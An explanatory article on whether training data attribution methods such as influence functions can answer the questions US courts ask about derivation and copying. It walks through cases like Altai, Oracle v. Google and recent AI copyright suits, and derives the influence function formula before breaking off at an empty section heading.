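# Can training data attribution answer the questions courts ask about derivation?

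## What do courts ask when one work is said to derive from another?

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example affected a machine-learning model's behavior, such as how likely the model is to produce a given piece of text. Copyright law has an older way of connecting a new work to an earlier one, which judges developed for songs, novels and computer programs. Since 2022, programmers, writers and musicians have been suing AI developers, claiming that the output of AI models derives from their work. Whether attribution can settle these claims depends on what a court needs to know.

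Suppose a programmer maintains an open-source library that reads calendar files. The programmer asks an AI coding assistant for a function that handles recurring events, and the assistant's code resembles the library's, with the same helper functions and order of checks, and even the same odd variable name. The programmer thinks the model copied the library. The model's developer replies that anyone who writes code to read that file format ends up with something similar.

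Anonymous programmers have spent four years suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools whose language models learned from millions of software projects on GitHub. A district judge dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerned a provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a licence notice, from copies of a work. Writing for the panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) held that the programmers could sue because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but ruled against them. The panel reasoned that, on the programmers' own account, the tools create new works that never carried the information, so they remove nothing.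 It did not reach a separate theory about the training inputs because the programmers had forfeited it. The panel also did not have to decide whether any output infringed a copyright.

To decide that for the calendar library, a US court would have to work through several questions that people tend to run together:

1. Did the developer use the library in training?
2. Did this output come from the library, or did it come from a common source or from independent creation?
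3. Is what the two share protected expression?
4. Did the output take enough of it?
5. Is the model itself a copy of the library, or a derivative work?
6. If there is liability, how much money is attributable to the library?

A complaint about an output succeeds only if the court agrees with the programmer that the output came from the library, that copyright protects what was taken, and that enough was taken to infringe. Training on the library matters to that complaint mainly as evidence of where the output came from. A claim about the model itself is a separate route to liability and could succeed even if no user ever saw an infringing output. Once infringement is established, the Copyright Act lets the owner claim losses and the infringer's profits, but only the profits attributable to the infringement.

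### Copying and unlawful copying

Lawyers use "copying" for two different findings, which the Ninth Circuit separated in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). The plaintiff claimed that Led Zeppelin took part of "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", an earlier composition by another musician. Plaintiffs in such cases must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected aspects of the work. The court split the second requirement into copying and "unlawful appropriation", and complained that people too often call both "substantial similarity".

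Factual copying means that the defendant took from the plaintiff's work. Independent creation is a complete defence, so two programmers who write identical functions without seeing each other's work have not infringed. Because direct evidence of copying is rare, a plaintiff usually relies on access (the defendant had the opportunity to see or hear the work) and probative similarity, which is similarity that suggests copying rather than coincidence, independent creation or a shared earlier source. This similarity can be in material that copyright does not protect. If the calendar library contains a misspelled comment and the model reproduces the misspelling, that is excellent evidence of copying.

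To prove unlawful appropriation, the plaintiff must show that the two works are substantially similar in protected expression. The Ninth Circuit uses two tests for this, and the plaintiff must satisfy both. The extrinsic test objectively compares specific expressive elements of the works after separating protected from unprotected material. The intrinsic test is whether an ordinary reasonable observer, without expert help, would find the expression similar. For the structure of software, many courts use the three-step abstraction-filtration-comparison test to separate protected from unprotected material.

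In *Skidmore* the plaintiff proved access but lost the case. Jimmy Page, the band's guitarist, admitted owning an album with "Taurus" on it, and the jury found that he and the singer, Robert Plant, had access to the composition. But the jury also found that the two works were not substantially similar under the extrinsic test, and it ended its copyright analysis there.

The court also dropped its "inverse ratio rule", under which strong proof of access lowered the amount of similarity a plaintiff had to show. The Ninth Circuit had adopted the rule in 1977 and applied it inconsistently, sometimes to whether the defendant had copied and sometimes to whether the copying was unlawful. The Second Circuit had rejected the idea as early as 1961, and most circuits that considered it later did the same. One objection is that if more access lowers the similarity required, complete access should remove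 the requirement altogether, yet a work with no similarity to another cannot infringe it. The judges added that access hardly distinguishes one defendant from another when most works are easily available online, and that the rule favoured owners of popular works for no reason found in copyright law.

An AI developer who trained on a public repository had about as much access to it as anyone can have. Under the old rule, proof of training might have helped a plaintiff establish similarity. Now, in the Ninth Circuit, that proof can support an inference of copying but does not help show that the works are substantially similar.

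Courts can skip the first finding. In *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney*, a New York case that did not involve AI, an unpublished novelist accused the author of the *Crave* fantasy series of copying major aspects of her manuscripts. The two writers had shared a literary agent, to whom the novelist had sent at least ten drafts and sets of notes. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) reports that the court assumed access and probative similarity for the sake of argument and considered only substantial similarity. Judge McMahon read more than 6,000 pages of fiction and ruled for the defendant, according to SDNY Blog's *After Reading 6,000 Pages of Romantasy Fiction, Judge McMahon Dismisses Suit*. Copyright covered the particular expression of the novelist's ideas, and the *Crave* books were not substantially similar to it, so even perfect evidence about where those books came from would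 not have changed the ruling.

Generative AI may also weaken the inference from similarity to copying. *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (Lemley, 2024) argues that if the human contribution to a work lies in the prompt, similarity between two outputs is poor evidence that one user copied the other's prompt. Lemley, who disclosed that he was representing the image-generator company Stability AI in two of the lawsuits, concludes that probative similarity is of little or no use in this setting. That seems too strong for the calendar library, whose human author wrote the code and can still point to the odd variable name as evidence. But courts will probably want better evidence of origin than they have needed before, and attribution can help provide it.

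### Derivative works

Copyright owners also control derivative works, but the ordinary sense of "derive" is misleading here. The statutory definition, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, begins with "a work based upon one or more preexisting works". It then lists examples, including translations, film versions and abridgments, and ends with "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted."

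Read by itself, the phrase "based upon" would cover almost everything a model produces. Plaintiffs in several early cases argued that every output is an infringing derivative work, whatever it looks like. *Generating Derivatives* (Bracha 2024) argues against this view with the example of a generated picture of two soccer players chasing a ball. The picture shares general patterns with many photographs in the training set but closely resembles none of them. Each photograph contributed a little to the model, and the model made the picture, so in a loose sense the picture comes from all of them.

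Bracha replies that copyright covers expression and leaves patterns, ideas and facts free. If every valuable use of a work made a derivative, owners could use the derivative right to claim what is deliberately excluded from the reproduction right. The closing phrase of the definition must therefore limit what counts as a derivative. To recast, transform or adapt something is to incorporate some of its expression while changing it. Likewise, according to the House report on the 1976 Act, a derivative "must incorporate a portion of the copyrighted work in some form." Bracha also rejects the fallback argument that a derivative may infringe with less similarity than an ordinary copy needs, because any plaintiff who failed the infringement test could then call the work a derivative and try again.

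The case law is less consistent than this, as Bracha acknowledges. In the 1980s two district courts held that story cassettes for a talking toy bear were infringing derivatives, although the defendants had written their own stories. In 1998 the Ninth Circuit, in *Micro Star v. FormGen*, reached a similar result for files that made a computer game generate new levels, which is uncomfortably close to how software libraries work. But courts have refused to treat a collectors' guide to soft toys as a derivative of the toys, or a lexicon as derivative merely because its author based it on the Harry Potter books. Bracha's argument is stronger, mainly because the alternative sets no clear limit on what counts as a derivative.

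His premise that no pattern in a model can be traced to one specific work is more open to doubt. It is a claim about engineering, and attribution researchers are trying to do this kind of tracing. Even if they succeed, that would not show that every output is derivative, because anyone may still use a traced pattern that contains no protected expression.

In May, *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (Whitford, 2026) reported that US judges still require plaintiffs to plausibly allege substantial similarity in claims about AI outputs. That month a New York judge dismissed the musician Tony Justice's derivative-works claim against the company behind the music generator Udio, with leave to amend, because the complaint lacked specifics (*Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit by musician Justice*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In July another New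 York judge dismissed an artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make derivative book covers, because the artist had not shown substantial similarity (*Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, Law360).

Judges disagree more about how much a plaintiff must produce at the start. Justice and other independent artists did better in August against Suno, a rival music generator. Judge Saylor wrote that "there is no categorical requirement that a plaintiff must produce the derivative work" at that stage, as quoted in MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026). The artists had no output matching their own songs. They offered about 100 outputs that resembled other people's songs, along with statements by Suno's chief executive about what the model could do. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026), this evidence made it plausible enough that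 an output similar to the artists' songs existed for the claim to proceed. The artists will still need to prove that such an output exists.

Whether an output is similar enough depends on what it takes from the original work. In October 2025 Judge Stein let a claim over ChatGPT outputs based on George R.R. Martin's fiction go ahead because a jury could find that the outputs incorporated his setting, plot and characters. The judge contrasted them with ChatGPT's summaries of news articles, which had repeated mostly facts, in a different style and at a different length (IPWatchdog, *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, 2025).

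Courts have been more skeptical of the idea that the model itself is a derivative work. Loeb & Loeb's *Richard Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023) reports that in November 2023 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called the theory "nonsensical" because a language model is in no way a recasting of the plaintiffs' books. But the theory would not be nonsensical if a model did contain copies of the works. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, decided the same year, the court could not tell from the complaint whether the image model held compressed copies of the artists' pictures or only statistically captured concepts, according to the law firm Finnegan.

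Fair use, which courts consider after these questions, is a defence that excuses copying that would otherwise infringe. It is the main issue in disputes over the copies that developers make for training, where the copying is clear without a similarity test. Judges disagree about whether large numbers of competing AI-made works count as harm to the market for the originals. National Law Review describes Judge Alsup rejecting that theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Judge Chhabria favouring it in *Kadrey*, though Chhabria still ruled for Meta. In June 2026 the authors suing Meta asked for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings, as Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported. The Third Circuit has since ruled against a legal research startup in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, but specified that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's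 *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Whitford points out that infringing outputs could also weaken a developer's fair-use defence of its training.

### What training does to a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them. Given some text, the procedure computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the parameters.

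The training program takes a passage and measures how badly the model predicts it. This measure is the loss. For a passage $z$ made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the usual loss is

$$L(z;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The correct next token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. A low loss on the calendar library therefore means that the model predicts the library's code well.

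The gradient, written $\nabla L$, gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step the other way, which makes the passage a little more probable. In practice it averages over a batch $B$ of passages at once:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{z \in B} \nabla L(z;\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

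where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers use refinements of this formula, but the principle is the same, and they repeat the step a huge number of times on different batches.

So no parameter belongs to the calendar library. Its files changed parameters across the whole model, in the same training steps as other people's files, and each change depended on the earlier ones. The finished model contains no record of who contributed what. One could measure the library's effect by counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again without the library and comparing the two models. This requires a full training run for each question. Influence functions are formulas that approximate the effect without retraining.

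Either way, the result concerns what caused a behaviour, which doesn't settle the copyright question of whether someone took protected expression. Suppose retraining without the library makes the recurring-event function far less likely. The programmer now has good evidence that the output came from the library, but may still lose because the shared lines might be only field names that the file format requires. Conversely, if other developers had pasted the library into a thousand projects, removing the original might change almost nothing, even when the output repeats the programmer's code line for line.

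## How do courts separate protected from unprotected parts of a program?

The abstraction-filtration-comparison test comes from *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, a dispute over mainframe software. Walker (1992) set it out for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The case is useful for thinking about attribution because the judges knew a great deal about where the defendant's program had come from, but that knowledge did not decide the outcome.

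Computer Associates sold a job scheduler for IBM mainframes. The program controlled when the computer ran each task. The mainframes could use any of three operating systems, and software written for one would not run on another without changes, so the company gave the scheduler a component called ADAPTER. It translated the scheduler's requests to the operating system into the form that the installed system required. The rest of the scheduler could stay the same on every machine.

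Altai sold a rival scheduler and wanted a version for a second operating system. James Williams, an Altai employee who later became its president, recruited his friend Claude Arney from Computer Associates. Arney knew ADAPTER well, and when he changed jobs in January 1984 he took copies of its human-readable source code, knowingly breaching his employee agreements. He persuaded Williams that Altai should build a similar component, without telling him where the idea came from, and wrote it in about four months. Roughly 30% of the code in the result, OSCAR 3.4, came from ADAPTER.

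Altai apparently learned of the copying only when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Williams then had the component rewritten. He locked away Arney's copy of ADAPTER, kept Arney out of the project, and gave eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR a description of the operating-system services the scheduler needed. They took about six months to produce OSCAR 3.5.

The trial judge, George Pratt, awarded Computer Associates $364,444 in damages and apportioned profits for OSCAR 3.4, and Altai gave up its appeal against that award. The remaining copyright dispute was about OSCAR 3.5, which no longer contained any of ADAPTER's source code. Computer Associates argued that it still had ADAPTER's structure, but Pratt found no infringement, and the Second Circuit agreed.

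ADAPTER clearly influenced OSCAR 3.5. Altai took the idea of a separate interface component from ADAPTER, and the rewrite aimed to keep as much of OSCAR 3.4 as the law allowed. The judges assumed that Altai had access to the ADAPTER code while writing the new version. Without ADAPTER, Altai would probably have built something different. In an amended version of the Second Circuit's opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992), the judges conceded that it may seem odd for someone who has benefited from illicitly obtained material to come out of a copyright suit relatively unscathed. They accepted this result to keep unprotected material free for everyone. They also revived Computer Associates' trade secret claim, since trade secret law can cover ideas and processes that copyright does not protect.

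### One program, many ideas

The Copyright Act denies protection to any idea, procedure, process, system or method of operation, however an author expresses it. This rule fits software awkwardly because software is text that people write to operate something. The leading precedent is *Baker v. Selden* (1879), about a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included ruled forms for using it. The Supreme Court held that the copyright in the book gave its owner no control over the system, or over forms that anyone using the system would need. Walker extended this reasoning to software, concluding that elements necessarily incidental to a program's function are also unprotected.

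Courts still have to find those elements. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the Third Circuit held that a program's purpose is its idea and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. The idea of the program in that case was "the efficient management of a dental laboratory". Since there are many ways to write such a program, nearly all of its structure counted as expression.

Walker rejected the rule, mainly because it assumes that a program contains only one idea. A program consists of smaller routines, each of which is itself a program and could have its own idea. If the idea of the calendar library is "reading calendar files", under *Whelan* its owner could claim the whole method for calculating when a weekly meeting next occurs, as long as some other method exists. Scholars had complained that the rule let the first company to enter a market monopolize basic programming techniques.

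Computer Associates argued that companies would stop investing in program design if copyright did not protect the results. Judge Walker saw some merit in this argument, but the Supreme Court had recently held in *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not entitle a work to copyright. A program's structure can therefore be the most expensive part to design and still receive little copyright protection.

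### The three steps

In the abstraction step, a court describes the plaintiff's program at increasing levels of generality. The lowest level consists of individual instructions, organized into modules, which are parts of a program that each do a particular job. At the next level, the court replaces the instructions in the smallest modules with a statement of what those modules do. It then does the same for the larger modules that contain them, until only the program's ultimate function remains. Walker compared this to retracing the designer's steps in reverse. For the calendar library, the levels might be a line that adds seven days to a date, a function that lists weekly events, a module that handles all recurring events, and the library's ultimate function, which is to read calendar files.

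Judge Learned Hand had described the same levels of abstraction for plays in 1930. As a description of a play leaves out more of the incident, it becomes more general, and at some point it becomes an idea that anyone may use. Hand thought no rule could locate this point, and wrote that nobody had "ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." The abstraction step only identifies the levels at which a court should look for it.

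In filtration, the court removes what copyright does not protect, level by level. Walker named three kinds of material to remove besides ideas.

The first is anything dictated by efficiency. The court applies merger, the rule that expression is unprotected where an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. A programmer could in principle perform most tasks in countless ways, but if only one or two are efficient enough to be workable, the expression has merged with the idea. The court therefore asks whether a particular set of modules is necessary to carry out its part of the program's process efficiently.

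Walker gave two reasons for this. First, if copyright protected the only practical way to do something, the owner would in effect own the idea. Second, the whole industry aims for efficiency, so programmers working independently may arrive at the same design. When two programs share an efficient structure, independent creation may be as likely an explanation as copying. Attribution could conceivably help with the second problem by showing that a model's efficient function did come from one particular library. The court would still filter the function out because of the first.

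External factors are the second ground for removal. This is the software version of scènes à faire, the rule that stock elements of a genre are free to use. Walker cited an earlier case about works on the Hindenburg disaster, in which German beer halls and greetings were more or less unavoidable. A programmer works under constraints such as hardware specifications, compatibility with other programs, computer manufacturers' design standards, the demands of the customers' industry and widely accepted programming practice. In an earlier case about software for the cotton market, a court refused an injunction partly because the market explained many of the similarities.

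Finally, the court removes material in the public domain. Walker included program elements that had entered the public domain through "freely accessible program exchanges and the like". Today's open-source code is also freely accessible, but it is usually still under copyright, and its authors allow others to use it on conditions. The programmer who wrote the calendar library doesn't give up the copyright by putting it on GitHub. But if the programmer took a date routine from someone else's project, that routine is not the programmer's original work and cannot support the claim.

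In the comparison step, the court looks at what survives filtering, which Walker called the "golden nugget". It considers whether the defendant copied any of it, and how important the copied portion is to the plaintiff's program as a whole. Pratt had filtered the defendant's program, but Walker preferred to start with the plaintiff's, partly because a court that concentrates on the defendant's program may overlook the copying of a small but vital part. The same reasoning would apply to a coding assistant that surrounds one copied function with a thousand new lines.

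Very little of ADAPTER survived to be compared with OSCAR 3.5. Pratt had gone through the programs level by level, with the help of Randall Davis, a computer scientist whom he had appointed as the court's own expert:

- The rewrite had left virtually no identical lines of code.
- The programs had similar parameter lists (the information that modules pass to one another) and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations). Most of these were in the public domain or dictated by function. The few others contributed too little to the program to justify a finding of infringement, and Computer Associates had not proved that they were substantially similar.
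- Both programs requested many of the same services from the operating system, but the operating system and the applications determined which services they needed.
- The organizational charts were alike because they were simple and obvious to anyone who knew what the programs did.

Computer Associates objected that obvious expression is still expression. Walker answered that "obvious" meant the charts followed from the task rather than from anyone's creativity, which made them scènes à faire.

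### An invented example

Suppose two companies sell programs that turn server logs, the files in which a computer records requests and errors, into daily reports. The owner of the older program sues the maker of the newer one. Experts agree that the programs share 20 structural features. This hypothetical assumes that the defendant has good evidence for every feature it wants to exclude.

| Group | Shared features | Result of filtration |
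|---|---|---|
| Dictated by efficiency (8) | Reading the log line by line instead of loading the whole file; dropping unwanted lines before analyzing the rest; preparing search patterns once at the start; counting errors in a lookup table; keeping only running totals after counting a line; splitting large files among processor cores; writing results in batches; saving the stopping place so that the next run can resume | Removed |
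| Dictated by external factors (5) | Reading fields in the order in which the web server writes them; using the operating system's standard severity levels; reopening the file when the operating system starts a new log; masking card numbers, as the customers' industry requires; ending with the customary code for success or failure | Removed |
| From the public domain (4) | A date reader, a command-line option reader, a text-table formatter and a routine for sorting very large files, all from sample programs whose author gave up the copyright | Removed |
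| Remaining (3) | A scheme of seven nested event categories named after kinds of weather; a report that five modules assemble in an unusual order, beginning with the quietest hour of the day; an event record whose eleven fields appear in an order that nothing requires | Compared |

The owner began with 20 similarities and now has three, but it could still win. If the weather categories organize the whole older program and are the reason customers buy it, a court could find that the defendant took something substantial. If all three features belong to an optional report that hardly anyone runs, the owner could lose, as Computer Associates did over its few remaining parameter lists. So the proportion of similarities that survives, 15% here, is a poor predictor of the outcome on its own.

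Even the three remaining elements are open to argument. Anyone may use the idea of naming errors after the weather, but the owner may be able to protect this particular set of seven categories and the way they nest.

Suppose the newer program's author admits to copying all 20 features from the older one. A court could then easily find factual copying, but the table would not change.

### Facts, and unprotected material as evidence

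The Tenth Circuit adopted most of the *Altai* test the following year in *The Gates Rubber Company v. Bando Chemical Industries, Limited*. The opinion (Ebel, 1993) describes a Gates program that helped salespeople choose the right rubber belt for a customer's machine. The program combined published formulas with mathematical constants that Gates had developed. Steven Piderit left Gates for Bando, a competitor, and wrote a similar program there. There was evidence that he had taken a copy of the original with him.

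The trial court found infringement, relying partly on the constants. The appeals court sent the copyright claim back because constants are facts, and someone who discovers a fact has not created it and so has no copyright in it. When the case returned, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado called this perhaps the most significant part of the appeals ruling (*Gates Rubber v. Bando*, 1995). The thousands of hours Gates had spent testing and refining the constants did not make them copyrightable. Gates did keep its trade secret victory, and the constants counted as valuable secrets.

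Ebel made the test more explicit. He proposed six levels of abstraction that would suit many programs: the main purpose, the architecture, the modules, the algorithms and data structures, the source code, and the object code (the binary form that the computer runs). The main purpose is always an unprotected idea. Source and object code are almost always protected unless merger or scènes à faire applies. The levels in between are harder to classify, and Ebel declined to generalize about them. He also listed facts and processes among the things to filter out, and said the comparison step is primarily qualitative and should be judged case by case.

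The order of the steps Ebel suggested is more important for attribution. He suggested that a court should often compare the whole programs before filtering out the unprotected parts, because unprotected similarities can be evidence of copying. The shared constants could not make Bando liable, but they may make it more likely that Bando also copied the protected parts.

This is consistent with Walker's view that a shared efficient structure is poor evidence of copying, because the two judges were thinking of different kinds of unprotected material. Any competent programmer might read a log line by line, so feature 1 of the log example is nearly worthless as evidence. An independent programmer would be much less likely to reproduce a long list of measured constants, or the misspelled comment in the calendar library. A feature is stronger evidence of its source when other people were less likely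 to come up with it, whether or not copyright protects it.

### Whose options count?

Filtration depends on the constraints programmers face, which can change over time. When Oracle sued Google over the Android operating system, the two sides disagreed about whether the court should consider the choices open to the original author or those open to the later copier.

The programming language Java comes with packages of ready-made functions. Each function has declaring code, which gives its name and inputs and places it within a package, and implementing code, which carries out the function. Google wanted Java programmers to be able to use familiar functions on phones, so it copied 7,000 lines of declaring code and the organization of 37 packages, but wrote its own implementing code. The trial judge held that Google was free to copy both the declaring code and the organization. Java requires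 a programmer who wants a function with the same specification to write the declaration in the same way, so the declaration had merged with the idea, and the organization of the packages was a method of operation.

In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2014), the Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial court on every point. (The Federal Circuit, which mostly hears patent appeals, had the case because Oracle had also made patent claims. It applied the Ninth Circuit's copyright law.) The judges held that merger depends on the options available when the author created the work. The function that returns the larger of two numbers is named "Math.max", but its designers could have called it "Math.maximum" or "Arith.larger". "Math.max" became the only possible name after they chose it. The judges allowed that three core packages might be different if nobody could have used the Java language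 without them, but Google had not made that argument.

The court took a similar approach to scènes à faire. Google's supporters argued that the Java groupings had become indispensable because programmers were so used to them. The court replied that the doctrine depends on the constraints the original author faced, so later popularity does not remove protection.

This matters for AI-generated code. A model might produce a function name because thousands of projects use it. If a file format required that name from the start, a court should filter it out. If one library's author invented the name and everyone else followed, merger would not be a defense under the Federal Circuit's reasoning, even though the name is just as common in the training data.

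The judges also said that the full test is meant for claims about structure and other elements beyond the literal text. If the defendant admits copying a distinct piece of code word for word, the court can concentrate on filtration. So a verbatim copy of the recurring-event function would raise a narrower dispute than a rewritten version that kept the same helper functions and order of checks.

The Supreme Court ended the case in 2021 without deciding whether the packages were copyrightable. It assumed "purely for argument's sake" that they were and held that Google's use of them was fair (Fed Circuit Blog, *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*). The vote was six to two. The Court reasoned that the declaring code was bound up with ideas that copyright does not protect, and that much of its value came from the programmers who had taken the time to learn it (U.S. Supreme Court, 2021). Justice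 Breyer wrote that the declaring code was, "if copyrightable at all", further from the core of copyright than most programs (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

Google had raised much the same concerns about function and compatibility under merger and scènes à faire. The justices considered them under fair use instead, where a court also weighs the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The Supreme Court has still not decided whether declaring code survives filtration.

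### Who has to show what is protected?

SAS Institute sells statistical software that customers operate by writing commands in the SAS Language. A British company, World Programming, made a competing product that runs the same commands. SAS claimed copyright in the "input formats", meaning the vocabulary and syntax of the commands, and the "output designs", meaning the form in which the results appear. It no longer claimed that World Programming had copied any lines of code.

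The trial judge held a special hearing on what was protected, using a procedure from an Eleventh Circuit case. The plaintiff first shows that it has a valid copyright and that the defendant copied as a matter of fact. The defendant can then present evidence that particular material is unprotected, and must specify why. If it does, the plaintiff must then establish precisely which parts are protected.

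World Programming showed that a 1976 version of SAS's software was in the public domain and that many of the current formats were identical or nearly identical to that version. It also showed that the SAS Language was free for anyone to use, and its expert identified statistical methods, conventional tables and graphs, open-source elements and other material to filter out. SAS answered that its work was creative and that it had plenty of evidence of copying. SAS's expert did no filtering, so the judge excluded his report and dismissed the case.

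In *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal by a vote of two to one. The majority held that an owner who faces persuasive evidence of this kind must identify the elements it is suing over and show that copyright covers them. Calling them creative or pointing out that other choices were possible is not enough. The point about other choices appears to conflict with *Oracle*, in which the same court relied on their existence to reject a merger argument. The decisions can probably be reconciled, because the existence of other choices can rebut a merger argument but not an argument that material is factual or in the public domain.

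SAS had already won about $79 million from World Programming in another court, on claims of fraud and unfair trade practices. SAS lost the copyright case even though it had valid registrations and, in the trial judge's words, "repeated evidence of factual copying". In the log example, once the defendant has supported its case for removing 17 features, the owner has to name the other three and argue that they are protected.

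Judge Newman dissented, arguing that the majority had put the burden of proof on the wrong party. By statute, a timely registration is evidence that a copyright is valid, and the Eleventh Circuit had warned that making plaintiffs prove protectability would force them to prove a negative. She also noted that SAS argued World Programming had copied 45 years of improvements to the 1976 version, and that World Programming's expert had conceded that all the input formats he examined had changed.

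### Selection and arrangement

Newman also objected to filtration itself, because authors often make original works out of unoriginal parts. No single word in a novel is protected, and the Supreme Court said in *Feist* that even a directory of bare facts can be protected if its selection or arrangement is original. A court that discards a program's unprotected pieces one at a time may end up with nothing, even if the programmer combined them creatively. The Federal Circuit had made the same criticism of the trial judge in *Oracle*, who had divided the declaring code into short phrases and found each unprotected. The judges pointed out that the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* is also a string of short phrases.

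The Federal Circuit majority in *SAS* accepted the principle, but replied in a footnote that an owner who relies on selection and arrangement has to support that claim with evidence like any other, and that SAS had offered none. It added that *Feist* does not protect every selection, and that the directory in that case did not qualify for protection.

A better reply is that abstraction comes before filtration, and a court is supposed to examine the program's structure at each level. An original arrangement of ordinary modules is itself an element at the level of architecture, so a careful court would consider it there before filtering it out. Ebel expressly allowed that a program's organization may be protected even when some of its parts are not.

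In the log example, the owner could argue that combining the 17 unprotected features in one program was an original choice, and claim the combination as a twenty-first feature. The owner would then need to explain what was creative about the combination and show that the defendant took it. Efficiency alone might explain why anyone would combine the first eight. Filtration can leave a creative arrangement protected, but a court working from a list of parts can easily overlook the arrangement if nobody lists it.

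### Terms that programmers would not use

Computer scientists have complained that courts do not state the test in computer science terms. The word "abstraction" is part of the problem. Programmers usually use it to mean an interface that hides the details behind it, such as the declaration of "Math.max", which they can use without knowing how the function works. When courts use the word, they mean describing the program with some of the detail left out. In *Oracle*, the declaring code was therefore an abstraction to the engineers who used it, but the judges saw its 7,000 lines as literal text, the least abstract level of the program.

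The phrase "structure, sequence, and organization", which courts have used since *Whelan*, has a similar problem. Walker approved of Pratt's criticism that the Third Circuit had treated the three words as synonyms and so misunderstood how programs operate. Pratt distinguished a program's static structure (roughly, how its text is laid out) from its dynamic structure (roughly, what happens when it runs). Two programs can perform the same steps in the same order even if their files look nothing alike. Walker's own test does not specify which structure a court should compare at each level.

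"Efficiency" is just as loosely defined. Walker likened it to finding the most concise proof, but engineers trade speed against memory, and both against the time it takes to write and maintain the code. Whether efficiency dictated the lookup table in the log example depends on which of these the programmer was optimizing for. Pratt worked with five levels of abstraction and Ebel with six, and neither court set a strict method for dividing a program. Judges can work without fixed definitions because they hear experts and decide one case at a time. Anyone who wants to automate filtration has to choose the levels and define efficiency first, and two reasonable sets of choices could filter out different features.

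## What do influence functions and related methods measure?

Attribution researchers work from a more exact definition than the courts' "efficiency" or "abstraction". Take a trained model with parameters $\theta$, a training example $z$, and an output $t$, such as the recurring-event function that the coding assistant wrote. Train the model again without $z$ to get new parameters $\theta_{-z}$. The effect of $z$ on $t$ is the change in loss:

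$$L(t;\theta_{-z})-L(t;\theta).$$

A positive number means the model predicts the output less well without $z$. The loss is a negative log-probability, so a rise of 0.7 means the model is about half as likely to write exactly that function, and a rise of 7 means it is about a thousand times less likely to. The example $z$ can be a passage or a file, and the same comparison can be made by removing a set of examples, such as every file in the calendar library.

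Influence functions estimate this change without the retraining.

### Deriving the formula

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much a single observation affects an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017, in experiments on small models. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, derive the formula by changing the weight of $z$ slightly instead of deleting it. With $n$ training examples and a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$, training looks for the parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ that minimize

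$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i;\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z;\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the original model. Setting it to $-1/n$ cancels the term for $z$, which is the same as removing it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z;\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

This must stay true as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, gives

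$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

That is how fast the parameters move as $z$ gains weight. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on $t$ turns it into the effect on the output:

$$I(z,t)=-\nabla L(t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, with one number per parameter.
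- $\nabla L(t)$ is the same for the output. The symbol $\top$ turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product comes to a single number.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters. It describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model.
- $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of that table. Where the training loss curves sharply, the other examples pin the parameters down, and extra weight on $z$ moves them very little. Where it is nearly flat, the same extra weight moves them a long way.

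The minus sign often causes confusion. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a negative $I(z,t)$ means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the loss on $t$, so $z$ helps the model produce that output. Multiplying $I(z,t)$ by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removing $z$. The result is positive for a helpful example, because removing it raises the loss. Some papers report this removal effect as the score, and others report something closer to $I$. A positive score marks a helpful example in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) but a harmful one in *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026).

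### An example with three numbers

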